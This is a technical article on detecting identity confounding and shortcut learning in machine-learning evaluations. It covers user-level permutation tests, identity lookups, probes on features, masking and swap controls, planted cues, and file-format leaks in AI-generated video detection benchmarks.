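Naryzhnyi and colleagues also found a limit to the bootstrap, which assumes that the trained networks are fixed. Two training runs of the same procedure, both using a different way of labelling the pages, differed by 5.3 points in accuracy on manuscripts. The bootstrap interval for that difference excluded zero, even though the difference was due to chance. A team should therefore train each model several times with different random seeds, and distrust any difference no larger than the spread between runs.

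The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few groups. The researchers used an exact test instead for a comparison on only 16 manuscripts. The test takes the difference between two models on each manuscript, flips the signs in every possible combination, and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If only five manuscripts differ, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With two it is 0.5, so a comparison in which the models differ on only two surgeons can never be statistically significant.

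### Two kinds of gap

A team can compare scores from two splits, or compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar items within one split's test set. Gupta did both and got very different numbers from the same type of model.

Each line of data describes a purchase in text, and organisations often buy the same thing again. Under a random split, the text of 58% of the Californian test lines also appeared in the model's training data. Gupta made a second split that kept all lines with the same text in one set. The accuracies below are for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses word counts.

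| Test lines | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random split, text seen in training | 56.0% |
| Random split, new text | 31.9% |
| Random split, all lines | 45.9% |
| Split by text, so that all text is new | 40.8% |

Within the random split, the model scores 56.0 on seen text and 31.9 on new text, a gap of 24.1 points. The overall scores on the two splits differ by 5.1 points. The random-split score combines seen text (58%) and new text (42%), so it is about 0.58 × 56.0 + 0.42 × 31.9 = 45.9. Including the lower score on new text accounts for 10 of the 19 points between the two gaps.

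The rest comes from the difference between 31.9% and 40.8%, both accuracies on new text. Gupta attributes this difference to the split by text leaving a more varied training set, which helps the model, and to near-copies and shared brand names that still link the training and test sets. The new items probably also differ between the two splits. Under a random split, an item bought dozens of times almost always ends up in both sets, so the new text is mainly rare purchases. The split by text also holds out common purchases, which may be easier to classify.

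The gap between splits measures how much the usual test overstates performance on new items. Comparing seen and unseen items within one test set measures how much better the model does on what it has seen, but the result also includes any difference in difficulty between common and rare items. On Twitch, a video-based split doesn't allow this second comparison, because almost every test clip is by a player who is also in the training set. A team can make the comparison possible by holding out some players completely, along with a few clips by each training player, and scoring one trained model on both groups. If the team rotates the players so that each is familiar in some runs and new in others, differences in difficulty also cancel out.

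Neither gap can serve as a standard correction for other people's results, because the gap varies by model. Between Gupta's two splits, a model that copies the code of the most similar training line lost 8.6 points, naive Bayes lost 5.1 and a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4. On a second set of purchases, from Washington State, the copying model scored 87.5% and the language model 87.1% under the random split, but the language model led by 3.5 points under the split by text. A team that used only the random split would therefore have had no reason to prefer the language model.

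Gupta could also compare the test with later use in a commercial product, where the model handles only purchases that match no earlier record. In one month, human reviewers accepted 351 of its 1,084 suggestions (32.4%), which is close to the 31.9% for new text and far from the headline 45.9%. Part of this agreement may be luck, because the 32.4% combines three organisations whose rates were up to nine points apart. Gupta also founded the company that sells the product.

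### Other causes of a gap

Each of the other explanations for a gap has its own check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Fewer distinct users in training | Give both models the same number of training users, and plot the user-disjoint score against that number |
| Harder test users | Compare the scores of the same users under both splits |
| Different mix of labels | Compute a baseline for each test set, or reweight both sets to the same mix |
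| Near-duplicate clips | Remove near copies, keep each broadcast in one set, and repeat the video-based split |
| Unequal tuning | Give both splits the same candidate settings and the same number of tries |

The number of users is the hardest to hold constant. In the manuscript study, each training set had about the same number of pages under both splits, but those pages came from at least 169 manuscripts under the page split and only 136 or 137 under the manuscript split. Naryzhnyi and colleagues therefore call their gap the combined effect of testing on unseen manuscripts and training on fewer manuscripts. On Twitch, the training set included nearly all 268 players under the video-based split and about 214 under the user-disjoint split. Little's argument that a model may underfit when some people are left out of training entirely applies here. If the user-disjoint score is still rising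 steeply as the team adds training players, a shortage of players explains part of the gap. If the score has levelled off well below the video-based score, adding more players of the same kind won't close the gap.

Near-duplicates matter most when a data set cuts one broadcast into many clips. Two clips a minute apart show the same match, opponents and score, so a model could match them without learning anything lasting about the streamer. Keeping each broadcast in one set removes this advantage but still allows the same streamer to appear in both the training and test sets. If the video-based score then falls to the user-disjoint level, the model was recognising broadcasts. Near-duplicates can explain very little of the difference between the two scores in the Twitch data, because the recorder took at most one clip per player per day.

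A gap can pass all these checks and still be harmless, as it was for LipNet. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (van Amsterdam, Clarkson and Stoyanov, 2021) describes models that divide a surgeon's movements into small units learned from the data. These models recognise gestures accurately in new attempts by familiar surgeons, but some of the units may appear in only one surgeon's movements. Such a model may do worse on new surgeons, but it can't have inferred the gesture just from who the surgeon was, since every surgeon makes many different gestures.

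## Testing directly whether the model recognises users

A model may do worse on new users because it trained on fewer people, or because it no longer benefits from a harmless familiarity with users, as LipNet did. To separate these causes from identity confounding, a team can train the model on labels that have nothing to do with the task. On a video-based split, a model can predict such labels only by using something that stays the same across a user's videos.

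### Shuffling labels among users

This is the idea behind the user-level permutation test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues. Applied to streams, it has six steps:

1. Divide the videos at random into a training set and a test set, and keep this division throughout.
2. Shuffle the labels among users. If Ann receives the label "novice", all her videos become "novice" in both sets.
3. Train a new model on the training videos with the shuffled labels.
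4. Score it on the test videos, also with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Train and score the model once with the real labels.

The scores from step 5 form the null distribution, which shows how well the model can do without any true link between play and label. The model gains from recognising users if these scores are well above chance (0.5 for AUC), but not if they are around chance.

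If the score with the real labels beats nearly all the shuffled-label scores in this distribution, the model learned something about the task beyond identity. A real score near the middle gives no evidence that it did. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

In the shuffled runs, identity is the only thing that can help the model. With real labels, the same model might reach a similar score by relying on the play instead. The null distribution therefore measures how high a score identity can produce under this training procedure. To conclude that the model depended on identity, a team also needs the model's score on new users.

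### The Parkinson's results

Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran the test on three collections of recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The largest came from mPower, a study in which volunteers recorded their voices on their own phones and tapped on the screens. The researchers put half the recordings in the training set and trained random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on 1,000 shuffles of the labels. In all three collections, the null distribution lay far above 0.5.

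The most extreme result came from the voices of 22 mPower participants, where the null distribution was centred on an AUC of 0.95. The AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of that distribution, so the model had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. Anyone who saw only that AUC would have thought the model was an excellent diagnostic tool. For tapping, also with 22 people, the real AUC was in the upper tail of the null distribution, so that model had learned something about the disease as well as recognising people.

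The researchers then repeated the test with larger groups, up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping, and the null distributions moved down towards 0.5. They explain that it is harder for a model to tell people apart when there are more of them. But everyone in the group of 22 had at least 100 recordings, while the largest groups included people with as few as ten. Having fewer recordings of a person also makes it harder for a model to learn to recognise them, so the number of people may not explain the whole fall.

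The Counter-Strike data have more players than the largest voice group and only about six clips per player, which should make recognition harder. But a logo in every frame gives a network much more identifying information than the 13 numbers that described each voice recording.

### Why underfitting can't explain these scores

Shuffled labels have no link to the features, so a model trained on them should score an AUC of 0.5 on new people, however many people it trained on. An AUC of 0.95 on such labels can't be an accurate estimate of diagnostic skill. Little attributed the gap between the splits to underfitting, but that can't explain this score, because shuffled labels leave no real link for the model to miss.

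*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, tested the situation Little had described. The simulation had 20 people, with each person's records drawn independently around their own average and no difference between patients and healthy people. A random forest still reached an AUC of 0.89 on a record-wise split. The permutation test found no sign of disease recognition (p = 0.47) but clear signs of identity confounding, so independent records don't protect against it.

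For the underfitting that they did find in the Parkinson's data, the researchers recommend adding more people.

### When a null above chance is harmless

A null distribution slightly above chance doesn't prove that the model recognises individuals. Suppose there are 20 expert and 20 novice streamers, and a network can classify skill perfectly but can't distinguish one expert from another. A shuffle might label 12 of the real experts and eight of the real novices as "expert". The network can then get 60% of the shuffled labels right by answering "expert" whenever the play is good. If the shuffle labels most of the real experts "novice" instead, the network can learn the reverse rule. Its average accuracy over all possible shuffles is about 56%. The average would be about 52% with 268 streamers divided equally between experts and novices.

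In the 2017 simulations, people had no individual traits, but a real difference between patients and healthy people still moved the median of the null distribution to 0.55. A median of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises people, while a median of 0.95 with 22 people is far too high for this effect to explain.

The 2017 paper includes a formal test for identity alone. It also shuffles the records, which breaks their link to the users, and then finds out how high the median would go by chance. In the simulations this took 300,000 training runs, against 10,000 for the basic test. For AUC there is a much cheaper approximation. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative test records, n in total and no tied scores, the chance distribution of the AUC is roughly normal, with mean 0.5 and variance

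φ² = (n + 1) / (12 n₁n₂).

With 81 expert clips and 81 novice clips, the standard deviation φ is about 0.046, so a null median above 0.59 is at least two standard deviations from chance. Chaibub Neto and colleagues warn that this quick check can miss real effects, as it did in a simulation where the median was 0.55.

### Running the test properly

Every step that uses the labels has to be repeated after each shuffle. Alve shows this using simulated data from 40 people with no real effect. When the analysis chose the best of eight models once and retrained only that model after each shuffle, it reported a significant result in 24% of runs at a nominal 5% level, compared with 4% when it repeated the choice after every shuffle. These rates are rough because there were only 25 to 30 runs per setting. For a skill model, the repeated steps include tuning the learning rate and any warm-up on skill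 labels. Freezing a network trained on the real labels and retraining only its last layer would not be enough.

Alve applies the test to a subject-wise split, where recognising people can't help and the null distribution should lie around 0.5, to check whether a model beats chance on new people. The test was more reliable for checking this than a bootstrap over people, whose 95% interval wrongly excluded chance in 10% to 17% of the simulated runs.

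Alve also computes the p-value slightly differently from Chaibub Neto and colleagues:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of shuffles. The extra 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which a limited number of shuffles can't justify. The smallest possible value is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.01 with 99. For a video network that takes three hours to train, 99 shuffles would need about 12 days of computing. But if the only question is whether identity can produce a high score, a handful may do. Five shuffles that all score near 0.90, where chance is 0.50, leave little doubt.

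When streamers have different numbers of clips, each shuffle also changes the mix of labels, so the team should compute a separate baseline for each shuffle.

### The limit to one label per user

Each user must have a single label, because the test gives all of one user's data another user's label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that the test doesn't apply directly to people whose label changes, such as patients whose disease becomes more severe. They suggest that restricted permutations might work there, but leave this for later research. A data set in which streamers move between ranks has the same problem.

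*What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on whether labels are fixed for each person. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, from 50 people who listened to a series of sounds. They used the same recordings for two tasks. One was to tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, where the label is fixed for each person. The other was to tell ordinary sounds from unusual ones, where the label varies within each person. They shuffled the Parkinson's labels among people and the sound labels among individual recordings. The table gives F1 in per cent.

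| Task | Split | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's or healthy | Record-wise | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | Subject-wise | 67.7 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary or unusual sound | Record-wise | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary or unusual sound | Subject-wise | 64.4 | 48.9 |

On the record-wise split, the network predicted random diagnoses almost as well as real ones. For the sounds, where knowing the person doesn't reveal the answer, its performance fell to chance when the labels were meaningless. Testing it on people left out of training lowered its score on the sounds by only about one point.

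The record-wise diagnosis scores also show a weakness of the permutation test. Shuffled labels already give 98.2%, so real labels can score only slightly higher, and the test can't detect what the network may have learned about the disease. Yet the subject-wise score of 67.7% suggests that the recordings contain some sign of Parkinson's, though it varied a good deal between runs.

### Naming the user and looking up the label

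Another test takes less compute because it needs only one additional model. The team trains this model to name the user in each video, without showing it any skill labels. For each test video, the team looks up the skill label of the named user. If these labels are as accurate as the skill model's predictions, identity alone is enough to produce the skill model's score.

In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) ran this identity lookup on EEG recordings from 33 people with major depression and 30 healthy people. They cut the recordings into two-second segments and measured AUC per segment and, after averaging each person's segments, per person.

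| Method | AUC by segment | AUC by person |
|---|---|---|
| Depression model, segments split at random | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| Depression model, people kept apart | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Identity lookup | not reported | 1.000 |

The lookup separated the two groups perfectly even though its model was trained without diagnoses. Identity is therefore enough to explain the perfect score on the random split, but the depression model may not have relied on it. The same kind of model still scored 0.959 on people it had never seen, and Ugail and colleagues accept that a real signal of depression may be present. So a lookup can be perfect even when a model's score comes mostly from learning the task.

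As with the muscle recordings in the UCR archive, the naming test needs recordings from another session or, for streamers, another broadcast. Ugail and colleagues used another data set to train a model to name 15 people from their first session. The model was right 98.7% of the time on other segments from that session. It was right 75.0% of the time 199 days later, where guessing gives 6.7%, so much of what identified a person had lasted for more than six months.

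### Forty children reaching for a bottle

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) used both kinds of test on the same data and found a real effect as well as identity confounding. The researchers recorded 40 hand movements from each of 20 children with autism and 20 without as they reached for a bottle. They averaged the model's output over each child's movements before assigning the child to a group.

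With a record-wise split, the model classified all 40 children correctly, even when its training data came from only four children, which is a warning sign. A model trained to identify the child was also always right. Cavallo and colleagues didn't convert these identifications into diagnoses, but looking up each identified child's diagnosis would also have given perfect accuracy. When they shuffled the diagnoses among the children 100 times, every record-wise score was above 50%, and the model did not do significantly better with the real diagnoses than with the shuffled ones (p = 0.17).

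The movements do appear to contain some trace of autism, although these results don't show it. With a subject-wise split, accuracy was 75%, significantly above chance (p = 0.01). So if a real score falls inside the null distribution, this test found nothing beyond identity, but a model trained and tested differently may still find something.

The study also supports the advice to validate on new users. When Cavallo and colleagues chose the model's settings on familiar children and tested it on a new child, accuracy was 58%, which was not significantly above chance. When they chose the settings on new children, using the same recordings and type of model, accuracy was 75%.

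### From a score to a recognition rate

The two tests can check each other. Suppose a data set contains 20 expert and 20 novice streamers with equal numbers of clips, and a model identifies the right streamer in a share q of the test clips. On shuffled labels, it gets all of those right. In the remaining clips, it has about an even chance of giving the right label. Its expected accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

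An accuracy of 0.90 on shuffled labels therefore implies that q is about 0.8. If a separate naming model also identifies the streamer in about 80% of the clips, the two results agree. If the naming model identifies 80% but the skill model scores only 0.60 on shuffled labels, q is only 0.2, so the clips contain more identity information than the skill model learned to use.

With the real labels, the model may also learn to judge skill. If it scores 0.93 with them, and we assume that it still recognises the streamer in 80% of clips and judges the play only in the other 20%, then its accuracy on that 20% is (0.93 − 0.80)/0.20, or 65%, which is a modest ability to judge skill.

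Here q is an effective rate, because a model that mistakes one streamer for another with the same label still predicts the label correctly. The "even chance" is slightly too high if the model picks another streamer at random, since only 19 of the other 39 have the same label.

Guessing is more accurate when the classes are unequal. In the Counter-Strike data, 56% of the clips come from section A players. If a network recognises the player in a fraction q of the clips, recalls that player's label, and answers "A" for the rest, its expected accuracy is q + 0.56(1 − q). Zhang and Wang's network had an F1 of 0.825. If its accuracy was close to that, I estimate that it would have needed to recognise the player in only roughly 60% of the clips to reach that score without judging skill.

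### Why finding identity in the features is not enough

Researchers often examine a trained network instead of retraining it. Before its last layer, a network turns each video into a list of numbers, called features, which the last layer combines to produce an answer. To test whether the features contain the user's identity, researchers can freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the user from the features, which takes very little compute.

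But a probe learns its own weights. Suppose the skill score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures aim and x₂ records the colour of the logo. If w₂ is zero, the logo has no effect on the score, but a probe can still identify the streamer from x₂. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) make this argument about chest X-rays in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. An earlier study had found that a probe could identify patients' race from the features of disease models, and concluded that such models were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues answer that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses race.

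The features may also contain information about identity simply because the video does, which is why Glocker and colleagues included a network with random weights as a baseline. If a probe identifies streamers just as well from an untrained network's features, its accuracy is not evidence of what the skill network learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, adds that features can carry information from earlier layers that later layers never use.

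It also matters to test detection methods on data with no shortcut to find. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding shortcuts in frozen features, and three of the methods reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that had none. Probes were not among the three, but a team can run the same check on a probe by shuffling the users' names among the videos and confirming that its accuracy falls to chance.

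### Removing identity from the features

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it and seeing whether the answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*, removing properties such as a word's part of speech from the features of BERT, a language model. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions.

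The simplest method removes directions from the feature space. If a probe predicts a property from the features along a unit vector w, the team replaces the features f with f − (f·w)w, and repeats this with new probes until none can predict the property. The team then passes the altered features to the original last layer and measures the score again. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites later work requiring such a removal to be complete, leaving none of the property, and selective, preserving other information. Any removal does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, a control that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes.

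Removing identity has a further problem when each user has only one label. The average features of all experts are an average over the individual experts, so if the removal makes every streamer's average the same, the averages for experts and novices also become the same. The last layer then has almost nothing left to separate them by, and the score would drop sharply even if the network had used only the gameplay. Removal therefore works better for a cue that streamers with different labels share, such as a common overlay design, than for identity as a whole.

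### Varying how strongly the features encode identity

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how much information about age a network encoded, instead of removing it. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. By changing the strength and sign of the training signal from this output, they made the shared features encode age more or less strongly. They trained 125 networks, with five random starting points for each of 25 settings. For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age, and they measured unfairness by how much the network's error rates varied with age.

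If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, the researchers conclude that age serves as a shortcut. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was −0.22 (p = 0.016), which is negative because a larger error means weaker encoding. The correlation became −0.67 when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease in the training data, and was no longer significant when they removed the link.

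Their clearest evidence that encoding age differs from using it comes from comparing networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The performance of networks trained on the balanced data differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age, compared with 47% for networks trained on the data with the strengthened link.

Brown and colleagues also tested a model for skin conditions. It encoded age and detected acne better at some ages than others, but they found no significant correlation between how strongly it encoded age and how unequally it performed (−0.18, p = 0.07). They conclude that something else caused most of the unfairness. However, −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treated as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so the two results differ only slightly.

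The method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure the size of its effect. Brown and colleagues warn that the method can mislead if the training signal doesn't change the encoding over a wide range, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, repeats the first warning and adds that the choice of fairness measure needs care. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites a study of synthetic brain images that similarly found that networks did not use all the signals encoded in their features.

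A team could adapt the method to streams by replacing age with the streamer's name, and unfairness with the gap in scores between familiar and new streamers. If that gap shrinks as the features encode identity less strongly, while the score on new streamers holds steady, the network was relying on identity. The accuracy of identifying streamers from the features can't fall to chance while the network still predicts skill. With 20 experts and 20 novices, a random guess is right one time in 40, but knowing the skill label raises that to one in 20.

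### Identity in features meant to capture motion

In *DiViD*, Gheisari and Genovesio (2025) built a network that separates how people move from how they look, which might seem to avoid the problem. It turns a video into one static code for appearance and a series of codes for motion. They tested it on clips of eight people performing 27 actions, such as waving and throwing.

To measure how much information ended up in the wrong code, they froze the system and trained two small classifiers. One predicted the action from the static code, and the other predicted the person from the motion codes. Their leakage measure, which is unrelated to sharing people between training and test sets, is the average of the two accuracies. It was 70% for DiViD and 85% and 99% for two earlier systems. Guessing would give about 8%.

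Gheisari and Genovesio report only the average of the two accuracies, which doesn't show exactly how well the motion codes identify people. But if the average is 70%, neither accuracy can be below 40%, because the other can't exceed 100%. So even in the best of the three systems, the motion codes identified the person at least 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. A skill model that received only these codes could still learn to recognise streamers. A team using the measure to check for this should report the two accuracies separately.

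The researchers also combined one person's appearance with another's motion to make new videos. In principle, a team could use this method to test directly whether a skill model relies on appearance, by putting a novice's appearance on an expert's play and seeing which label the model gives. But a classifier recognised the intended action in only 31% of DiViD's swapped videos, so the swap would probably not preserve the play well enough for this test.

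### Choosing a test

| Test | Cost | Main assumptions | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level permutation test | One full training run per shuffle; a few to detect identity, 99 or more for a useful p-value | One label per user; labels interchangeable among users | Identity alone can produce this much of the video-based score; a real score above the null shows that the model also learned something else |
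| Identity lookup | One extra training run | One label per user; naming tested on other broadcasts | Identity is sufficient to explain the score, but the model may not use it |
| Probe on frozen features | One small classifier | Comparison with an untrained network and with shuffled names | The features contain identity |
| Removal from the features | Several probes and a new scoring run | Removal is complete and selective, and the cue is not tied to the label | The model's answers depend on what was removed |
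| Shortcut testing | Many training runs; 125 for each of Brown and colleagues' X-ray data sets | The training signal changes the encoding over a wide range | The outcome changes with how strongly the features encode the attribute |
| Leakage between appearance and motion | One video encoder and two small classifiers | The two accuracies reported separately | Features meant for motion still contain identity |

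## Finding which cue gives the streamer away

A model that scores well on shuffled labels recognises streamers, but it could be using their logos, faces or compression settings. To find out which, a team changes one thing in the videos at a time and measures the score again. Each change also affects the picture in other ways, so each needs its own control.

### Masking a region

Suppose a model scores 0.83 on a video-based split and 0.58 when a black box covers the webcam. The model may have relied on something under the box, or the box itself may have disrupted its predictions.

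In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and counted how often the ResNet-50 network changed its answer. Its answers changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. When they blacked out half of each picture at random, the network often answered "maze" or "crossword puzzle", so it seems to have been classifying the pattern of black squares. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem in medical scans, where masks that leave a tumour fully visible still push a model towards "healthy".

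A control mask measures this disturbance. It has the same size, shape and colour as the first mask, lies about as far from the edge, and hides about as much of the game's display, but leaves the webcam visible. If the control lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.76, 0.07 of the 0.25 drop comes from covering any similar area, and the other 0.18 is specific to the webcam region. Several control positions give a steadier estimate than one. Zhang and Wang's mask over the edges lowered F1 from 0.825 to 0.531, but they report no control mask.

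The mask also has to be in the same place for everyone. If it follows each streamer's webcam, its position may identify the streamer just as well as the face did. One fixed mask over every place where a webcam appears avoids this, but it hides more of the game.

Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet became much more stable after training on images with half the squares removed at random. A team can therefore include random masks in training and then cover the suspected cue at test time. Retraining with the cue always covered instead tests whether a network can do as well without it.

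If masking a region lowers the skill score more than the control does, the model used something in that region, which could still be evidence of skill rather than identity. Applying the same mask to the input of a model that identifies the streamer helps to distinguish the two. If that model also becomes less accurate, the region carries information about identity. If the skill score also falls on the user-disjoint split, the region probably carries evidence of skill as well.

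A cue may still matter even if masking it doesn't lower the test score, because a model that has learned both the logo and the face can use one when the other is masked. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed an answer because the other seven outweighed it, and a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured how much the model's output score changed found all eight. A team should therefore record the model's output scores as well as its answers, and try masking several cues together.

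### Training on one part alone

A team can also train a model on one region, on the sound alone or on a single frame. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025) measures the bias of a video benchmark as the best score that any model reaches from a restricted input. For streams, a single frame is useful because it shows almost no play but includes the whole logo, face and overlay. If a single-frame model matches the full model on a video-based split, a model can reach that score without following the play.

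As with the identity lookup, such a result shows which cue is sufficient, but the full model may still use something else. A low score is also ambiguous, as it was for the single regions of the Counter-Strike screen.

A cue can be in an input that usually has little effect on the model's decision. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a test on medical images paired with text. The text normally dominated the decision in 71.7% of cases, but after the researchers planted a hospital marker in the images, the image dominated in 77.7%. Their method flagged every case with an image shortcut but only 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, on groups of at most 15 inputs. A team that rules out sound because it scores poorly on average could therefore miss a few streamers whom the model recognises by an alert noise.

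### Swapping the cue between streamers

A swap gives stronger evidence than a mask, because the play stays the same and no blank area appears. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection had a source tag in a corner, and one classifier had learned to rely on it. With the tag cut out, the classifier could no longer recognise those horses. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

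In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model relies on a cue. They added the cue to inputs that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then calculated the share that switched to the class associated with the cue. They treated a model as relying on the cue if this share was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the share was below 0.1. For streams, this would be the share of clips rated "novice" that become "expert" when an expert's logo is added.

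The control is to paste another novice's logo into the same clips with the same software. Alavi's results show why the control should use the same operation. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits when it compared suspected cues with minor pixel changes, but none when it compared them with edits of the same kind, such as one background replaced by another of the same type.

If the model's answer changes to match the swapped logo, the model uses the logo, at least in clips like these. If it doesn't, the face and overlay may have outweighed the logo, so the next step is to swap all three. The webcam picture is harder to swap cleanly because differences in lighting and size leave visible seams.

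### Planting a cue to check the method

A team can check a method that finds no cue by planting one and seeing whether the method detects it. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white patch of four by four pixels to images from four standard datasets, in a different place for each class. They trained three kinds of network, whose accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patches and much lower on images without them. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of tiles, lost the most accuracy, and convolutional networks lost the least. Longer training and higher learning rates made the networks depend more on the patch.

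These experiments show how readily networks learn a tiny cue, but the ranking may not hold for video, because the images were small and the patch always revealed the class. Every training image also contained the patch, so part of the drop after removing it could come from testing on images unlike those in training.

In a stream study, the planted cue should identify the streamer, not the class. Each streamer could get a small coloured square in a randomly chosen place, the same in all of that streamer's clips. The team retrains the model, then moves squares between streamers to confirm that it has learned them, because a model that already recognises everyone by their logos may not use the squares. Testing whether masking or a heat map finds the squares makes sense only if the model has learned them. A method that finds a bright square may still miss a faint tint or a slight blur, so some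 planted cues should be barely visible.

### Re-encoding every file alike

Masking can't hide a streamer's compression settings, but a team can re-encode every video with the same encoder, settings, frame rate and picture size. If the score falls, the model was using something that re-encoding changed, which could be the streamer's settings or fine detail that helps to judge aim. As a control, the team can compress each original file a second time at its own settings, which also degrades the picture but keeps the differences between streamers. If the score doesn't fall when all videos get the same settings, the model may still be using traces of the first compression that survived in the pixels.

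Re-encoding is central to *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated video. Benchmarks for detecting such video combine clips from many generators with real clips from only one or two collections. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the collection, much as a skill model can by recognising the streamer. The usual test holds out one generator at a time but takes its real clips from the same collections used in training, so only the generated clips are separated by source, as they would be in a user-disjoint split.

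The researchers distinguish two ways a detector can pick up a clip's origin, through the file container and through the signal. The container includes facts that software can read before decoding any pixels, such as the length and type of each frame. The signal is the picture itself, which reflects how people filmed, cut and compressed the clip. A team can give every container the same settings, but making the signal uniform would also erase the traces of generation that the detector should find.

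Compressed video has three types of frame. An I-frame can be decoded on its own, a P-frame stores changes from an earlier frame, and a B-frame stores changes from both an earlier and a later frame. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of frames of each type in a clip. The table gives its AUC for distinguishing real clips from generated ones.

| Benchmark | As published | Equal length | Re-encoded | Both | Both, with fixed frame pattern |
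|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 0.999 | 0.578 | 0.975 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| AIGVDBench | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.929 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| GenVideo, with added real clips | 0.839 | 0.704 | 0.952 | 0.613 | 0.500 |
| DVF | 0.893 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.625 | 0.500 |

On GenVidBench the median real clip has 250 frames and the median generated clip 16, so length alone is a strong cue to which clips are real. Re-encoding doesn't remove this difference, but reading the same number of frames from every clip does. On AIGVDBench, however, the real clips then had mostly P-frames and the generated clips mostly B-frames. Combining re-encoding with equal frame counts still left a leak on three benchmarks, because frame types depend on the video's content. For instance, the encoder may code a frame from scratch when the shot changes.

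The researchers eliminated this leak by imposing one pattern of frame types on every clip and dropping clips shorter than two seconds. Every clip then has the same frame-type counts, so the AUC from those counts must be 0.5. On AIGVDBench, this removed a third of the clips, including everything from two generators. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) calls its data set "shortcut-free" after standardising bitrate, resolution, frame rate and content. Those steps don't control the encoder's choice of frame types, so that claim still needs a test like this one.

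### Comparing two sources with the same label

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured what the signal reveals about origin by training classifiers to tell two collections of real clips apart. Both collections are labelled "real", so any difference between them is due to origin. Of the four benchmarks, only GenVidBench has two labelled real collections.

| Features | Real vs generated | Real vs real | Real vs generated, after refitting on AIGVDBench |
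|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a general image network | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| ReStraV, a detector | 0.931 | 0.586 | 0.673 |
| WaveRep, a detector: final scores | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.981 |
| WaveRep: internal features | 0.999 | 0.777 | 0.999 |

CLIP's features separate two real collections almost as well as they separate real from generated clips, so its score of 0.852 is weak evidence that it detects generation. But a high real-vs-real score doesn't prove that a detector relies on origin, for the same reason that a probe on frozen features doesn't. WaveRep's internal features reveal a lot about origin, yet WaveRep did equally well on the second benchmark. That result may overstate its performance, since it had trained on two of the benchmark's five generators.

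ReStraV had a low real-vs-real score but still lost most of its advantage when the researchers re-encoded every GenVidBench clip at eight frames per second. Its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.601. ReStraV reads 24 frames from a two-second window, so it has to repeat frames when a clip runs below 12 frames per second. In the published files, it repeated frames only for generated clips, but after re-encoding it did so for every clip.

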